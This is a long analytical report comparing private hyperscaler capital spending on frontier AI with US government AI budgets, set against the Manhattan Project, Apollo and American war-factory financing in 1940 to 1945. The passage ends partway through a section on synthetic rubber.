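# Will state investment overtake private investment in frontier AI, and what would drive national AI spending?

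## What counts as state investment, and how much each side spends

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta build these models. The work depends on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power used to train and run models. In 2026 private companies pay for almost all frontier AI. Governments mostly buy AI services and fund research, although some have started to buy shares in AI companies or plan their own data centres. Whether governments could come to outspend private companies, and what would push them to, depends a good deal on which spending one counts.

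Most of the private money is capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The largest spenders are the hyperscalers (the companies with the biggest cloud data centres), chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of these companies' spending, quoted Google as telling investors that about 65% of its latest spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The remaining 35% went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. A government that bought a large stock of AI chips would therefore have to spend much of the same money again within a decade to replace them.

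### From customer to owner

A government can involve itself in six main ways. To see how they differ, suppose a company wants to build a $10 billion AI data centre.

Procurement is the weakest form of state investment. The government buys AI services as any customer would, and the company raises the $10 billion itself. If demand disappoints, the company's shareholders and lenders take the loss, while the government can stop buying when its contract runs out. Long purchase commitments are harder to classify, because a government that has promised to buy capacity for ten years carries some of the risk that nobody else will want it. The *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) lists purchase commitments next to loans among the incentives for manufacturers.

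Tax relief comes a little closer to state investment. The state gives up revenue, for instance by letting a company deduct equipment costs sooner, but the company still chooses the project and raises the capital. If the data centre fails, the state has still given up the tax, and the owners bear the loss on the building.

State investment in the strict sense begins when public money goes into compute, models or AI companies, so neither of these qualifies. The lightest form is a loan guarantee. For example, the owners might put $2 billion into a data centre and a bank might lend $8 billion, with the treasury promising to repay the bank if the company cannot. If the company fails and the data centre sells for only $5 billion, the owners lose their $2 billion and the treasury pays the bank the missing $3 billion. If the company prospers, the guarantee costs the treasury nothing. A direct state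 loan exposes the treasury to the same loss, but the treasury must provide the whole $8 billion at the outset.

With a grant, by contrast, the state spends the full amount, say $1 billion, on the first day. It cannot lose any more, and it has no claim on the profits if the data centre does well. With an equity stake, the state becomes a part owner, with or without votes, and shares in any gain. Lenders are repaid before shareholders when a company fails, so the state would probably lose its whole stake before the bank lost anything. Under outright ownership, the strongest form, the state builds the data centre itself or nationalises the company that did, and taxpayers take any gain or loss in full.

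This order reflects how far the state takes over the company's role. The possible loss does not always follow the same order, since a guarantee on $8 billion of debt can cost more than a $1 billion shareholding. The stronger forms have precedents in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) lists equity investments, loans, revenue sharing and voting rights among the terms that federal agencies have agreed with private firms. Many of those deals were in critical minerals, semiconductors and quantum computing, which are close to frontier AI, but the deals do not yet cover the companies that build it.

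### Three meanings of "overtake"

The obvious way to test whether the state has overtaken private investors is to compare how much each spends on frontier AI in a given year. Yearly spending is also the measure with the best figures.

State control depends on who decides how most frontier compute is used, and a state can gain a lot of control with very little money. The Defense Production Act, a US law from 1950, lets the president put government orders ahead of all others, so a government that used it on cloud companies could direct chips it had not paid for. A state can also spend money without gaining control, as when it pays for a data centre and leaves a company to run it.

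State investment can also be measured by risk, meaning who pays if the build-out goes wrong. A government's exposure can be much larger than its recorded spending. The Office of Strategic Capital, the Department of War's in-house lender, wants $20 billion of "credit subsidy" for fiscal year 2027 to use against $200 billion of lending authority that it already has. Credit subsidy is money set aside for the losses the government expects on its loans, so in principle $20 billion in the budget could support ten times as much lending. The office lends to defence suppliers and developers of critical technologies, and the department's overview does not earmark the money for AI, but the same arithmetic would apply to an AI loan programme. A state could therefore bear most of the risk in frontier AI years before it outspent private investors, or without ever outspending them.

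### What private companies spend

By the end of October 2026, the four hyperscalers had told investors to expect combined capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion for the year, up from a forecast of about $640 billion in January. Fitzgerald's tally puts Amazon at about $220 billion, Google at $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft at $170 billion and Meta at $135 billion to $145 billion. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same ranges.

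Not all of this spending is for AI. IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*, citing the New York Times, reports that the four companies' spending roughly tripled in two years, with most of it going to AI. Amazon's total also includes warehouses. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, and some of the division's spending supports ordinary websites and databases.

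The four companies' guidance also omits some private spending. Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI and others, is not one of the four and expects to spend $90 billion to $95 billion in its 2027 fiscal year. The guidance excludes the roughly $33 billion that outside investors are supplying for two Meta data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas. Meta is paying the remaining fifth of the expected $41 billion cost and will start to pay rent on the data centres in 2028 and 2029.

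Forecasts for 2027 differ mainly because the forecasters count different companies. Fitzgerald counts the same four companies. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* charts the average expectation of market analysts. *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*, from the Italian news site Key4biz, reports an estimate by the credit rating agency Moody's. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports one by the market research firm TrendForce. The German news item *2 Konzerne zahlen über 40 Prozent* (2026) reports the highest forecast, from the bank Morgan Stanley.

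| Forecast | Companies counted | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | $720–740 billion | about $1 trillion |
| Analysts' consensus, from Vanguard | Hyperscalers | $777 billion | about $1.1 trillion |
| Moody's, from Key4biz | The same four, Oracle and CoreWeave | over $800 billion | possibly over $1 trillion |
| TrendForce, from Telecompaper | The same four, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion |
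| Morgan Stanley, from *2 Konzerne zahlen über 40 Prozent* | Large cloud groups and specialist data centre operators | not given | about $1.66 trillion |

Even the lowest of these implies growth of more than a third in one year. The companies have been vaguer. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects to increase its capex "significantly". However, the four companies' combined guidance slipped slightly in October, after Microsoft cut its figure because other firms were late delivering capacity, and Moody's analysts warned that higher financing costs could eventually hold spending back. Vanguard's consensus forecast is nearly flat after 2027, at between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year to 2030.

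"Private AI investment" can also mean the money that investors such as venture capital funds put into AI companies through private financing rounds. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, put this at $285.9 billion for the United States in 2025, about 23 times the figure for China. This measure leaves out acquisitions, share sales on the stock market and government-backed funds, a gap that matters most for China. It also includes many companies that have nothing to do with frontier models. Of the $344.7 billion invested worldwide, $143.2 billion went to the category that covers AI infrastructure, models, research and governance, and the rest went to areas such as medicine, robotics and finance.

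Adding the $286 billion to the $730 billion would be a mistake, mainly because it would count some spending twice. The Stanford total includes funding rounds like the $40 billion OpenAI raised from investors in 2025. AI developers then spend much of what they raise on compute, which Stanford HAI notes is largely rented cloud capacity. The cloud company has already recorded the cost of the chips and buildings as capex, so the sum would include both the money a developer raised to rent a data centre and the money a hyperscaler spent to build it. The two figures also cover different years and different territory.

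### What the US government spends

The US federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research and development in fiscal year 2025, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The four hyperscalers' capital expenditure for 2026 is about 220 times as large, but it pays for buildings and chips rather than research projects.

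A fairer comparison is with the spending recommended by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise it. In 2021 the commission called for doubling non-defence AI research funding every year, to reach $16 billion by fiscal 2025 and $32 billion by fiscal 2026. Actual spending in 2025 was about a fifth of that year's target, and less than the roughly $4 billion the commission's schedule implies for fiscal 2023.

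The large sums are in defence, at least on paper. In its April 2026 overview, the Department of War asked for $46 billion in fiscal 2027 for "sovereign AI infrastructure". It argued that the armed forces had been buying scattered clusters of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, as needs arose, and that this was inefficient and fiscally unsustainable. Most of the money would go on computing that the government itself owns: a central backbone, regional centres at home and abroad, and container-sized units for use in the field. Part would go to facilities that contractors own and operate, which is closer to procurement than to state ownership.

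Reports on the same budget give several other totals. Mondaq's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a law firm's summary, gives $58.5 billion for AI and the systems that link the services' sensors and commanders. That sum includes the $46 billion, which the summary describes as a multi-year investment, and $6.8 billion for fitting in-house and commercial AI into weapons platforms and other systems. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reported $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of hardened data centres cleared for classified work and the supercomputers to fill them. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* found $4.2 billion in the procurement accounts, on a line that had no money in fiscal 2025 or 2026. The two smaller sums look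 like portions of the $46 billion, though neither outlet explains how they fit together.

Congress has not approved the $46 billion, and its prospects are poor. The whole sum was in a $350 billion package that the administration wanted to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by simple majority. Senate appropriators moved part of that package into the regular defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The article names missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions as priorities but does not mention the AI infrastructure. On 12 November President Trump was still pressing for the full package, although it was unclear whether enough Republicans would vote for it (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*). On 5 December the White House budget director, Russell Vought,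 said that reconciliation was no longer the path for next year and that the administration would look to "different vehicles", according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*.

If Congress provided the full $46 billion, that would equal about 6% of the four hyperscalers' 2026 capex.

### The private total against the economy and the defence budget

Expressed as shares, the private total is easier to compare with state programmes of other periods. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1,072.7 billion for defence and puts that at 3.22% of US gross domestic product (GDP). From those two numbers, and the midpoint of the hyperscalers' guidance:

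- GDP ≈ $1,072.7 billion ÷ 0.0322 ≈ $33.3 trillion
- Capex as a share of GDP ≈ $730 billion ÷ $33.3 trillion ≈ 2.2%
- Capex as a share of the defence bill ≈ $730 billion ÷ $1,072.7 billion ≈ 68%

The last result depends on which defence budget is used. MeriTalk's *From Golden Dome to Drones* reports that the president's full $1.5 trillion request is $445 billion above the previous year, which implies about $1.05 trillion for fiscal 2026. The share is roughly 70% when measured against the fiscal 2026 figure and just under half when measured against the full request.

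The 2.2% figure overstates what the companies put into AI in the United States, because it includes their spending abroad and on things other than AI. Microsoft, for example, has pledged $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure in India, and Google $6.4 billion for data centres and cloud infrastructure in Germany. The Congressional Research Service cites a projection that AI-related investment by all companies in 2026 will be more than $1 trillion worldwide and close to $600 billion in the United States. The US amount would be about 1.8% of GDP, which is probably the better figure for a strictly American comparison.

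Either way, to overtake private investment in yearly spending, the US government would have to spend an additional sum on AI equal to roughly half to two-thirds of the defence budget every year. If the analysts' consensus for 2027 holds, that sum would be the size of the entire Senate defence bill. Governments could also take the lead without doing much, if private spending fell sharply while public spending continued.

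### Why governments pay at all

Advocates of public money for AI give four main reasons, and these tend to point towards different instruments.

Economists usually justify state investment by pointing to benefits that private investors cannot capture. CSIS argues that companies underinvest in research whose gains spread to everyone, such as work on AI interpretability (the study of how models work internally), cybersecurity and privacy. Stanford HAI cites a 2004 estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 3% of the social return on major technologies. This is a good argument for research grants, and CSIS treats public and private research as complements, with federal money funding early ideas that companies later develop. The argument is weaker for building data centres, which private investors seem willing to fund. The Congressional Research Service raises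 the opposite worry, that new technologies often attract too much capital, as happened with canals in the 1830s and the internet in the 1990s. It adds that concentrated investment by governments and others could divert money from the rest of the economy.

The Pentagon's request is based on security. Military users want computing that can hold secrets, survive an attack and operate near commanders in the field, and a commercial cloud company may have little reason to build that on its own. This argument supports state ownership, or contracts so specific that they come close to it. It is less clear how much compute the argument justifies, since the military can have secure data centres without the state training its own frontier models.

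A lack of private finance could justify state investment in the industries and infrastructure that support data centres, but that case is hard to make for the data centres themselves in a year when four companies plan to spend over $700 billion. The Department of War wants $1 billion to start a National Security Investment Fund, and DefenseScoop reported that its budget documents describe "persistent underinvestment" in manufacturing capacity, energy systems, communications networks and logistics. The same case could be made for data centres if lenders pulled back, because the big builders already plan to invest more than the cash they generate, according to Moody's. Loans, guarantees and equity are the natural tools for addressing a lack of private finance.

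Dependence on foreign suppliers matters most to countries without frontier companies of their own. Their governments talk of sovereign AI, meaning compute or models that a foreign company or government cannot withdraw. In 2026 the United Kingdom launched a £500 million fund (about $675 million) to reduce its reliance on foreign AI and back domestic start-ups. The four hyperscalers spend that much in about eight hours, so the fund is almost certainly not meant to match their spending. Although the United States has suppliers at home, the Pentagon also used the word "sovereign" for its $46 billion request, where it means computing owned by the government instead of by American companies.

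## The Manhattan Project and Apollo: programmes with no private market

The US government paid for the atomic bomb in the 1940s and the Moon landings in the 1960s, and no other customer could have bought either. Advocates of a government AI project often cite the two programmes to show how much a determined state can spend, but private companies were spending almost nothing of their own on either goal.

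### The decision to build a bomb

The Manhattan Project began from fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt in a letter that a chain reaction in uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible, and that he believed the German government was supporting research on it. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official Department of Energy history, Roosevelt at first worried about where the money would come from. He approved uranium research that October because he thought the country could not risk Hitler alone having such a weapon. Germany made little progress towards a bomb during the war, but the Allies did not learn this until 1944, when the American programme was already close to its peak.

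Roosevelt approved full-scale plants on 28 December 1942. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, had given him a cost estimate of $500 million according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, or $400 million according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011). The project eventually cost about $2 billion.

Bush also advised Roosevelt on how to keep the request away from Congress, writing that defending it before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". At first the War Department used money that Congress had voted for other purposes. By 1944 that money was no longer enough, so officials asked congressional leaders to put $800 million into a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight members of Congress knew what it was for, the New York Times reporter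 Catie Edmondson told the newsletter Statecraft in *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*.

The secret became harder to keep as the project grew. In February 1945 the under secretary of war, Robert Patterson, described "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress about a project that employed 120,000 people and nobody would explain (*Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Patterson, 1945). The War Department had already stopped a Senate committee under Harry Truman from visiting the site in Washington state. Albert Engel, a Republican congressman who often investigated military waste, was now threatening to demand an inquiry. Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being".

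### Private contractors on public plant

The Army had money and legal authority, but not enough engineers who could design and run chemical plants on this scale. It therefore hired companies to build and operate plants that the government owned. The most important was the chemical company DuPont, which took on plutonium production. Plutonium was one of the two materials that could fuel a bomb.

DuPont did not want to produce plutonium for the Manhattan Project. Its engineers spent a week reviewing the research and concluded that regular production in 1945 was possible but unlikely, according to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*. The work would also drain the company's short supply of technical staff. DuPont accepted after General Leslie Groves, the project's director, said the outcome of the war might depend on it. The government agreed to pay all costs plus a fee of one dollar,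 own any resulting patents, and protect the company against losses and liabilities. DuPont turned down a profit because critics had called it a "merchant of death" after the First World War, but in return it insisted on complete control of the plutonium work. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that the government paid the dollar only years later because the contract took so long to terminate.

This was outright state ownership, with the company supplying only its expertise. Most of the money went on industry rather than science. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, found that about 80% of the $1.89 billion spent by the end of 1945 went on the plants that made uranium and plutonium for the bombs, and only 4% on the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed them. Nearly three-quarters of the total was for plant, probably meaning construction and large one-off purchases,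 and the rest was for running costs.

### The decision to go to the Moon

Apollo was also a response to a rival, but this time the rival really was ahead. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, and the United States created NASA the following year. In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first human, Yuri Gagarin, into space. That month President John F. Kennedy asked whether the United States had "a chance of beating the Soviets" to a crewed Moon landing, and asked for a programme "in which we could win". NASA could answer quickly because it had been studying a landing since 1959, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. Later that year, Congress agreed to fund the landing.

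Unlike the secret Manhattan Project, Apollo was public, because a victory that nobody saw would have done little for American prestige. NASA justified its spending to Congress each year. It built its own space centres and launch sites, and hired companies such as Boeing and Grumman to build the rockets and spacecraft.

### What the programmes cost

In the Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, Deborah Stine put spending in each programme's peak year at 0.4% of GDP. The table combines her figures with The Planetary Society's totals and shows what the same shares would come to in 2026, with US GDP at about $33.3 trillion.

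| | Manhattan Project | Apollo alone | All of NASA in the Apollo years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 | 1960–1973 |
| Total cost, in dollars of the time | $2.2 billion | $25.8 billion | $49.4 billion |
| Peak year, in dollars of the time | roughly $1 billion | $3.0 billion | about $6 billion |
| Peak year as a share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| The same share of GDP in 2026 | $133 billion | $133 billion | $266 billion |

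The Congressional Research Service dates the Manhattan Project's peak spending to 1946, while Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* dates it to 1944, which fits the other evidence better. Stine found that the peak year took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP, which implies that federal spending was around 40% of GDP. It was that high during the war, when defence alone took more than 40% of GDP in 1943 and 1944, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020), but not in 1946. Spending on the bomb also reached $100 million a month by mid-1944.

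Sources on Apollo disagree by a factor of two. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, put the peak at 0.8% of GDP. They were counting everything NASA did, including science missions and the earlier Gemini flights, whereas Stine's 0.4% was for Apollo alone. That explains only part of the gap, because Stine's own figures show Apollo receiving $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in fiscal 1966:

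- Apollo: $3.0 billion ≈ 0.4% of GDP
- NASA, on Stine's figures: $4.5 billion ≈ 0.6% of GDP
- NASA, on Berg and Ho's share: about $6 billion ≈ 0.8% of GDP

The remaining difference comes from accounting. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, went through NASA's old budget submissions and found that the commonly used yearly figures, which Stine used, covered only the agency's research and development account and omitted the accounts that paid for buildings and staff. For the same reason, Stine's total for Apollo was $19.4 billion, while Dreier's was $25.8 billion and NASA reported $25.4 billion to Congress in 1973. Over the whole programme these indirect costs added about a quarter to the direct ones, so Apollo's own share in 1966 was perhaps nearer 0.5%.

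Either share is well below the four hyperscalers' 2.2% of GDP for 2026, which is nearly three times NASA's share at its peak. Dreier calculated in *Project Apollo 1960*, a spreadsheet of the programme's costs, that the 14-year lunar effort would cost $717 billion if it took the same share of the 2020 economy. Scaled up to the 2026 economy, that is about $1.1 trillion, which the four companies would spend in roughly 18 months at their 2026 rate.

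### One customer

Only the government could have paid for either programme. It was the only possible buyer of an atomic bomb, and in 1942 no commercial use for plutonium could have repaid the cost of Hanford, the Washington state site where DuPont made it. The only buyer for a Moon landing was a government that wanted to beat the Soviet Union. NASA spent $6.6 billion on the Saturn V, Apollo's largest rocket, and the last one flew in 1973 to launch NASA's own space station, Skylab. Some components, most notably microchips, had other customers, but component sales could not have paid for a landing.

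Stine's third case was energy technology, which had private buyers. After the 1973 oil crisis, the government spent heavily on energy research in the hope that companies would sell the results. The programme peaked at 0.1% of GDP, a quarter of the share for the bomb or Apollo, and its goals sometimes conflicted. In 1980 Congress also set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large projects that industry considered too risky. It closed in 1986, partly because energy prices had fallen and partly because the Reagan administration did not support it. The case for publicly funding a technology with private buyers can weaken as soon as the market changes, which could not happen to the bomb because it had no private market.

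### After the race

Spending on Apollo peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. Part of the later fall was normal, since designing and testing a spacecraft costs more than flying it. But NASA's whole budget fell sharply too, and the government did not start another programme of the same size. The sixth and last landing took place in December 1972. In its next budget proposal, NASA wrote that Apollo had met its objectives and that "FY 1974 funding is not required".

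NASA's budget for fiscal 2026 is $24.4 billion, or about 0.07% of GDP, less than a tenth of its peak share. Its Artemis programme aims to return astronauts to the Moon, but with much less urgency than Apollo. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) puts the cost of Artemis up to the first landing at roughly $105 billion, compared with $290 billion for Apollo, both in 2025 dollars.

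Spending on nuclear weapons took a different course. In September 1945 DuPont asked Groves to find another company to run Hanford, and it left the following year despite a plea from Patterson, by then secretary of war. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the Korean War began in 1950. That year the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the Army, asked DuPont to build a plant at Savannah River in South Carolina to make materials for the hydrogen bomb. The company agreed, again for its costs and one dollar, after asking President Truman to confirm in a letter that the project mattered to national security. It ran the plant until 1989.

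Brookings' *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996* puts the total for nuclear weapons at $5.8 trillion in 1996 dollars, including the future cost of dismantling and cleaning up. That is about 270 times what the Manhattan Project had cost by the end of 1945, although most of it paid for delivery systems rather than the weapons themselves. Rivalry with the Soviet Union drove spending on both nuclear weapons and Apollo. Nuclear spending probably lasted longer because each side's arsenal gave the other a reason to keep spending, whereas one successful landing settled the race to the Moon.

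### How far the comparison with AI holds

Two of the conditions that produced these programmes, a rival and military uses, also exist for AI. Many in Washington see the United States as racing China, and a commission that advises Congress has already called for an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The Pentagon wants to own more of its computing because AI has military uses. The German case suggests that the size of any American programme would depend on what officials believed about Chinese progress, whether or not they were right.

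Secrecy is a weaker parallel. The military may well want to keep an AI project secret, but the spending would be much harder to hide than it was in the 1940s. In 1944 a programme costing 0.4% of GDP was only about 1% of defence spending. A programme of that relative size would now take about 12% of the Senate's defence bill, which is too much to put under a vague heading without attracting scrutiny.

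The comparison with frontier AI fails most clearly on ownership. In 1942 no company had a plutonium plant, so the government could build one without taking over a private business. In 2026 private companies own most of the chips, data centres and leading models, and sell AI services to businesses and consumers. A government that wanted to run frontier AI as it ran the bomb programme would have to duplicate those assets or take them from owners who would expect compensation.

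The government would also find AI companies harder to bargain with than DuPont, which expected the Manhattan Project to fail, wanted protection from losses and was eager to leave. AI companies have investors who accept the risk of failure for the chance of profit. DuPont's terms, a one-dollar fee with the government owning the patents, would offer those investors nothing. The government would have more bargaining power if investors lost confidence and the companies needed public money to finish their work.

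A state AI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo would not overtake private spending. An AI project at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would cost about $133 billion a year, or 18% of the four hyperscalers' 2026 capital expenditure. One at NASA's peak share of GDP would reach 36%.

AI also has no obvious equivalent of a bomb test or a Moon landing. Stine thought that a single clear goal was one of the main things the two programmes had in common, and reaching the Moon gave Congress a point at which it could stop paying for Apollo. In frontier AI, the goal moves whenever a company releases a better model. If governments started to spend heavily on such a race, they might find it harder to stop than the United States did after Apollo.

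## American war factories, 1940 to 1945: the state pays for capacity that companies would not risk

In 1940, private investors owned almost all of the American aircraft, aluminium and machinery industries. Over the next five years, the government paid for most of the country's new factories. This wartime factory building is a closer precedent for AI than the Manhattan Project, because the state overtook private investors in industries where they were already established.

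The historian Gerald White (1949), in *Financing Industrial Expansion for War*, put total wartime spending on industrial facilities at about $25 billion. The government directly financed nearly $17 billion of this, or two-thirds, compared with about a tenth of the $6 billion spent in the First World War. White thought the earlier share was misleadingly low, because the War Department had often let contractors include the cost of a new factory in the price of their goods, so taxpayers paid for factories that the contractors kept.

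US GDP totaled roughly $900 billion between mid-1940 and mid-1945. Spending on new industrial plant therefore averaged about 2.8% of GDP, and the government's part about 1.9% of GDP. The four hyperscalers' capital expenditure for 2026 is between the two, at 2.2% of GDP.

### Why companies held back

In May 1940, as German forces advanced through France, Roosevelt called for the United States to make at least 50,000 aircraft a year. American companies had made about 30,000 in total by 1939, according to American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories*. Aircraft makers wanted the orders but were wary of paying for new factories, because military orders might stop long before a plant earned back its cost. Many business owners also expected Depression conditions to return after the war, according to EBSCO's *United States Begins Mobilization for World War II*.

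An early attempt to persuade companies to build war plants failed. In the summer of 1940 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government bank founded during the Depression, offered the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright a loan for the full cost of an engine plant near Cincinnati. The company would repay $800 for each engine it sold to the Army and Navy, owe payments only as it made those sales, and own the plant after the war. Clifford Durr, the bank's general counsel, objected that Curtiss-Wright would get a factory without risking its own money. The company still turned the loan down. Fear of an idle plant cannot be the whole reason, since the terms protected the company if orders stopped. A law against war profiteering also capped its profit at 8% of the contract price, and the $800 repayments would have made its profit look larger.

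Alcoa, the only American aluminium producer, assured officials that it had enough capacity for the defence programme. They relied on this until a new estimate showed a shortfall of at least 600 million pounds. Machine-tool makers, whose lathes and milling machines every other factory needed, remembered the War Department abruptly cancelling their contracts after the First World War. Most were small firms that could not easily borrow. Eugene Grace, the head of Bethlehem Steel, accepted that the country would need more steel plant, but he expected it to have "no commercial value" and would not spend shareholders' money on it.

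### From tax relief to state ownership

Bankers and pro-business officials wanted private money to pay for the expansion, and they favoured tax relief. In October 1940 Congress let companies deduct 20% or more of the cost of a defence plant from their taxable profit each year, instead of the usual 5% for buildings and 10% for equipment. Companies still had to raise the money themselves, and they would own idle factories if demand vanished. They used the relief for about $6.5 billion of plant, roughly a quarter of the total. Most of the projects were small, and the War Department's approvals averaged less than $300,000.

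Officials also tried a type of contract under which the government repaid the cost of a factory to the company's bank in 60 monthly instalments. The conditions were so burdensome that these contracts covered only $342 million of plant.

Durr argued instead that if the government was going to put up most of the money, it should own the factories and lease them to companies that knew how to run them. Congress authorised this in June 1940, although Senator Robert Taft warned that it would let the government go into any business it liked. In August the Reconstruction Finance Corporation set up a subsidiary, the Defense Plant Corporation, to do this. White found that mobilisation officials at first intended it only for factories that no manufacturer would want to keep. It became the main way of financing war factories as the alternatives disappointed.

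The corporation's first lease, with the car maker Packard, shows how the arrangement worked. The corporation paid for $8 million of machinery to make Rolls-Royce aircraft engines and kept ownership of it. Packard paid a rent of $1,500 for each engine it delivered to the US government, which it could include in the price of the engine. It also had an option to buy all the machinery later, at cost plus 4% interest a year, less either 10% depreciation a year or the rent already paid, whichever gave the higher price. After five years, the depreciation formula would set a minimum of:

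- $8 million × (1 + 5 × 4% − 5 × 10%) = $5.6 million

If Packard had no use for the machinery by then, the company could leave it with the government. The state therefore carried the risk that the plant would be worthless in peacetime, while Packard risked running it badly.

The corporation built what the armed services asked for, and often approved a project within a day. The services paid part of the cost at once and promised to pay the rest once Congress voted them the money. This let them begin up to two and a half times as much construction as they could have paid for directly. The corporation also ordered machine tools before any factory had asked for them, and advanced 30% of the price. These orders covered nearly half of the machine tools made in the United States from 1941 to 1945.

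By the end of the war the corporation had financed more than 2,300 facilities for $9.2 billion, about 37% of White's $25 billion. American Affairs attributes two-thirds of new capacity to the corporation alone, but White attributes that share to the whole government. The corporation still dominated some industries, with its investments accounting for 96% of American synthetic rubber production, 90% of magnesium, 71% of aircraft and aircraft engines, and 58% of aluminium.

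Its weakness was bargaining with companies that had no rivals. Jesse Jones, who ran the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, took over the aluminium talks in 1941 and agreed that Alcoa would keep 15% of the profits from the government's plants while the government covered any losses. The dispute over these terms caused months of delay, and less than a tenth of the new aluminium capacity was ready when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. Durr resigned over a similarly generous deal with Bethlehem Steel. After the war, auditors criticised the corporation's "excessive disregard of cost" and could not establish exactly how much it had invested in each plant.

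### What the factories added to the economy

The usual statistics long understated the scale of this investment. The economist Robert Gordon argued in 1969 that $45 billion of American investment had been "mislaid", largely because figures for private capital left out government-owned plant run by companies. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, Alexander Field (2025) used Gordon's numbers to estimate that this plant added about 8% to private manufacturing capital in 1941, 27% in 1942, 41% in 1943 and 50% in 1944.

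The factories produced what the government wanted. American companies made more than 96,000 aircraft in 1944, and aluminium capacity grew almost eightfold. Economists dispute whether the factories also made the economy more productive. Gordon argued in 2016 that the mobilisation laid the foundations for the growth that followed the war. Field measures total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that go into it, and finds that in manufacturing it fell by 1.4% a year between 1941 and 1948, after growing by about 3% a year from 1929 to 1941. He argues that this happened because companies switched suddenly to goods they had little experience of making, and most of what they learned was of no use once they stopped making them. Hugh Rockoff, in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, called Field's book persuasively argued,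 but Gordon remains sceptical.

Field's estimate of the fall in manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948 depends partly on counting the government's plant as productive capital. Leaving it out of his formula would reduce the fall to roughly 0.5% a year. That is still a poor result after the 1930s, and the comparison avoids the worst problems of wartime prices because production was mostly civilian in both 1941 and 1948. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) reports a steeper fall of 5.1% a year up to 1945, but this is less certain because nobody can say reliably how many older bombers one new bomber was worth. The case for the factories therefore rests mainly on winning the war and only weakly on later growth.

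### Synthetic rubber: when doubt met urgency

By April 1942 Japan had cut off about 97% of America's natural rubber supply, according to Field's *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (2025). The country had used about 781,000 long tons (2,240 pounds each) in 1941, mostly for tyres, and had no good substitute. It made only about 230 tons of synthetic rubber that year, according to American Affairs' *The U.S. Synthetic Rubber Program*.

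Companies saw the risk of losing Asian natural rubber but would not pay for synthetic rubber plants themselves. Synthetic rubber cost more than natural rubber, so a plant would lose its market as soon as Asian supplies returned. Standard Oil of New Jersey, which held the American rights to a German process for making it, had been asking for government support since 1939. In November 1940 officials proposed a programme to make 100,000 tons a year. Jones rejected it, and in February 1941 he cancelled the effort because he did not want to pay for "expensive plants" except in an extraordinary emergency. He agreed to 40,000 tons that May. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, nobody had started building plants for butadiene, the main ingredient. By April 1942 the target was 800,000 tons.

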